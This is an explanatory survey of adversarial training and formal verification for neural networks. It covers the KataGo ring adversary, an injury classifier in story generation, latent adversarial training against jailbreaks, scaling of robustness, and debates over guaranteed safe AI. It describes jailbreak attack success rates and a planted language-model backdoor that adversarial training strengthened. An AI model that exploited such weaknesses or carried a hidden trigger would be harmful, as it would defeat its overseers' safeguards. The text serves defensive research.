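A proof over a region of inputs requires a precisely stated property and a verifier that can handle the network. Both are usually missing for large language models.

Verification of large networks is limited partly by memory. A verifier that uses linear bounds normally keeps the weights and large matrices of bound coefficients on one graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) computed bounds for a synthetic network with one hidden layer of about 1.07 billion weights. This took 27 GB on one processor, or 13.5 GB on each of two. But splitting a deeper network this way forces the verifier to use interval arithmetic in places. On a six-layer digit classifier, this shifted the bounds by up to 792, which makes them useless for comparing class scores. Splitting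 only the weights leaves the bounds unchanged but saves much less memory. More hardware helps with storage, but bounds still loosen with depth and the number of cases still grows.

A separate problem is the lack of a formal property to verify. The rule "Never describe an injury" doesn't define a set of allowed output scores, so somebody has to read each sentence to judge whether it complies. Developers can still alternate between attacks and retraining, but the argument that the repair loop terminates depends on a verifier to prove that the network is safe, and without a verifier the loop ends when the attacker gives up or the money runs out.

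### Nine rounds of attack and retraining in Go

The board game Go is a good test of how far such a loop can get. Its rules are exact, each player has a limited choice of moves, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

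In 2023, Tony Wang and other researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group first, which any amateur would do. The adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one. The adversaries could query the defended network but could not see its weights.

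In December 2022, KataGo's developer started adding hand-written ring positions to the training games, at first in 0.08% of games and later in a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary.

**Repeated retraining.** Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of the following loop:

1. Train KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stops rising.
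2. Freeze KataGo and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games or reaches a compute limit.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which might judge groups of stones too locally to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer to play at the level of top professionals.

The last column of the table gives the compute used to train the adversary as a fraction of the compute used to train the defended program. The adversary's compute includes the training of any earlier version it started from.

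| Defence | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Trick without a ring | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Same ring adversary | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Same ring adversary | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Last adversary from the loop | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
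| | Same adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Ring, trained outside the loop | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Another ring, trained outside the loop | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Adapting the original adversary to beat the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer. This ratio is high because the transformer had little training. Even without adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, so convolutions can't be the cause of the weakness.

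After each round of retraining, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had just trained on, and it also beat all the earlier ones. But each new adversary found another version of the ring, with a different size, position or group inside. People barely notice these differences and can defend against every version in the same way. The retraining therefore generalised poorly, even within a single type of failure.

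It also caused some drawdown. With equal search, the original KataGo network beat the retrained one in 66% of games.

More search helped the defender. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training hardly improved the adversary. The defences made attacks harder and sometimes narrower, but none removed the weakness. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to find attacks, which would let a defender train on many more kinds of failure. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of mainly through self-play.

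### An early attempt with language models

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, wanted a language model that would continue stories without ever introducing an injury to a character. One model wrote the next sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected any sentence that seemed to introduce an injury. They counted any injury that the classifier let through as a failure.

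The researchers trained a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts. They then attacked it in three ways, adding the failures to the training data each time:

1. Contractors wrote examples by hand (1,492 for training).
2. A language model paraphrased those examples, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted (12,514).
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score (4,904).

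The classifier was deliberately strict, rejecting any sentence it judged to have more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. This discarded about a quarter of harmless sentences but hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the generator could generate another sentence.

On ordinary generated text, the first classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. After all three rounds of adversarial training, it again missed 2. Finding a new failure did take longer:

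| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Doubling the attacker's time to 26 minutes is a gain, but a determined attacker can easily work for that long. Many of the contractors' later examples were borderline, such as an implied death in the past. However, when the researchers used the tool themselves, they still found explicit injuries that the classifier accepted.

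The unchanged failure rate is weak evidence either way, because two failures are too few to measure it well. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than one injury in a million would require testing it on about three million injuries without a miss. Only about 2.4% of the test excerpts contained an injury, so people would have to label over 120 million excerpts. Random testing therefore can't replace a proof when even very rare failures matter.

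### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training is harder with text than with images because an attack can't change a word by a small amount, as it can a pixel, and has to search through many possible replacements. Latent adversarial training avoids this search by attacking the network's internal activations, which can change continuously.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version. Split the model into early layers f and later layers g. Each training example has a request x, a harmless reply y and a harmful reply ỹ. The attacker looks for a change δ to the internal values that makes the harmful reply as likely as possible:

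minimise over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with the size of δ at most ε

The trainer then holds δ fixed and changes the weights θ to make the harmless reply likely despite the attack:

minimise over θ: L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The attacker uses projected gradient descent, as with images. Sheshadri and colleagues attack four layers at once because this usually worked better than attacking one. The attack changes only the activations at the request's tokens. They also train on ordinary conversations to limit drawdown.

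The method was tested on Llama 3 8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, using plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent). The baseline, refusal training, teaches the model to prefer refusals over harmful replies and involves no attack. The latent version also attacked the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input words.

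| Training | Average attack success | Highest attack success | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

On the older Llama 2 7B, latent training did at least as well as R2D2, which searches for attacks in the text itself, on all but one measure. Latent training took 9 times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while R2D2 took about 6,560 times as many. The saving in processor time over R2D2 was smaller, about 36-fold.

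These results are strong for the compute required, but Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand. The limit ε also doesn't correspond to any known limit on changes to the text. A real attack may move the internal values further than ε, and many changes within ε may not correspond to any text. The certificates that Hsu and colleagues computed for repaired text classifiers have the same weakness.

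Backdoors are a harder test, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the training examples. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor they had planted in a language model. A latent attack changes the network's internal values directly, so it may activate the hidden behaviour without the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding such attacks to training made it easier to remove planted backdoors when the trigger was unknown. The trainer still needed a rough description of the bad behaviour, which a real defender may not have.

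Two papers from 2026 reduce the data and computation the method needs. *Latent Personality Alignment* replaces examples of harm with 66 statements about personality traits. Earlier versions of the method used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 harmless ones. The model learns to keep to the desired traits under latent attack, and harmful requests are used only for testing. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* reduces computation by training a small correction to the weights instead of training all the weights.

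### Model size and the balance between attack and defence

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are automatically more robust. If they were, developers could simply wait for models to grow. The study used models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spam detection.

In models without safety training, the effect of size on robustness depended on the task. In one family of models, an attack on film-review classifiers succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam classification, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

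Adversarial training helped models of every size. Each round added 200 new attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they needed more in total.

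Some of this robustness carried over to attacks not used in training. When the attacker moved the added text from the end of the prompt to a slightly earlier point, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model reliably resisted attacks that put the text at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relationship was roughly a straight line with a slope s below 1, so

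attack compute ≈ c · (training compute)ˢ

If s were 0.5, a defender who quadrupled the training compute would only force the attacker to double theirs. At a fixed model size, the attacker therefore gains when both sides increase their compute at the same rate. But c was higher for larger models, so a defender who also keeps enlarging the model might eventually gain the advantage. This extrapolates from one kind of defence and fairly simple tasks. Howe and colleagues note that defences that need less compute, such as latent training, could change the slope.

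*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and supports the earlier finding that larger models aren't consistently more robust, while more attack compute predictably helps the attacker. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) finds that size doesn't predict robustness across seven models, and that the models' ranking depends on how attack success is judged. Small differences between published success rates therefore mean little.

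Newer models aren't always more robust. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), three Anthropic models resisted most automated attacks. On the attacks used against all three, success rates ranged from 2.7% to 8.2%, and the newest model was the weakest.

### What has been proved about language models

Researchers have proved properties of parts of language models, but nothing close to "never helps with a crime". The attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, are among the largest of these parts. An attention head determines how much each word draws on the others. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a head keeps giving the most weight to the same word under every small change to the embeddings.

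Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer that both detect repeated names. Through their proofs, Zhang and colleagues found a difference between the two that ordinary inspection had missed. With changes of up to 0.0005 to each embedding value, they certified one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one. At 0.002, they could certify neither. Changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the certified regions contain no sentence except the original.

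Beyond the first layer, the method estimates error from samples and enlarges the estimate by a safety factor, so the results for larger models are weaker than proofs. Zhang and colleagues used it to certify 41% of cases on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, taking about 45 minutes per sample. Attacks had failed in 91% of cases, so many of the uncertified ones may be stable too.

Other researchers prove more useful properties of much smaller components. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that pick the largest number from a list. The proofs are shorter when they use an explanation of how the network works, but small unexplained errors add up and make the method hard to extend to larger models.

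*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) goes further in one respect, because its proofs cover inputs of every size. The researchers trained small blocks alongside language models and designed them so that each trained block amounts to a finite table. Two finite calculations on the table determine whether the block always answers correctly. The same researchers had already proved that a language model's arithmetic was exact for numbers of any length, by checking the limited set of situations that a single step can depend on. Both proofs relied on a precise definition of the right answer and a computation that broke down into finitely many cases, and open-ended conversation has neither.

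### The dispute over guarantees for general AI systems

Some researchers think powerful AI systems should still need formal guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that if failures of AI systems become at least as dangerous as failures of critical infrastructure, the systems should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk, developers should have to supply the evidence that their systems meet those standards.

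The proposed guarantee needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proofs for image classifiers and aircraft networks, by contrast, cover only a network's inputs and outputs. Even if an advisory network is proven to recommend the right turn, whether the aircraft avoids a collision also depends on the sensors, the pilot and the other aircraft.

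In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that nobody can build an adequate world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove what will happen. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and such data are rarely available outside a laboratory.

To verify that an AI system will never design a molecule that harms people, the world model would have to predict what any molecule does in a human body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that we don't know what much of human RNA does.

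The ACAS Xu networks support part of this objection, since the researchers who verified them eventually accepted violations of one of the safety properties. If experts can write the wrong property for such a simple system, a specification for a general assistant will probably contain many more mistakes, and proving that the assistant meets the specification can't reveal them.

One reply is to start with computer programs, whose rules are already complete. People wrote those rules, so a developer can prove, without modelling any biology, that a program never writes outside its own memory. AI systems could produce such programs along with their proofs, and nobody would have to verify the AI system itself. Hatfield-Dodds favours building verified software but argues that it can't replace safety work on general AI. Developers who built only verified tools would lose out to competitors with more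 capable systems.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes another way to handle networks that are too large to verify. His team trained a small network to add numbers, automatically extracted the algorithm it had learned as a Python program, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. A user could then run the program instead of the network, which would no longer need to be verified. But addition is an easy case because its specification fits on one line. Extracting a program from a language model wouldn't define "harmless". Better automated provers wouldn't either, since they speed up the proof but people still have to write the specification.

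Tegmark would accept a guarantee that puts a numerical limit on the risk rather than ruling it out, as regulators do for medicines. He wants the law to forbid artificial general intelligence without such a guarantee. Such a law would answer Hatfield-Dodds's point about competition if every developer had to obey it. Dickson's objection would remain, because a calculated probability of harm is only as reliable as the world model behind it.
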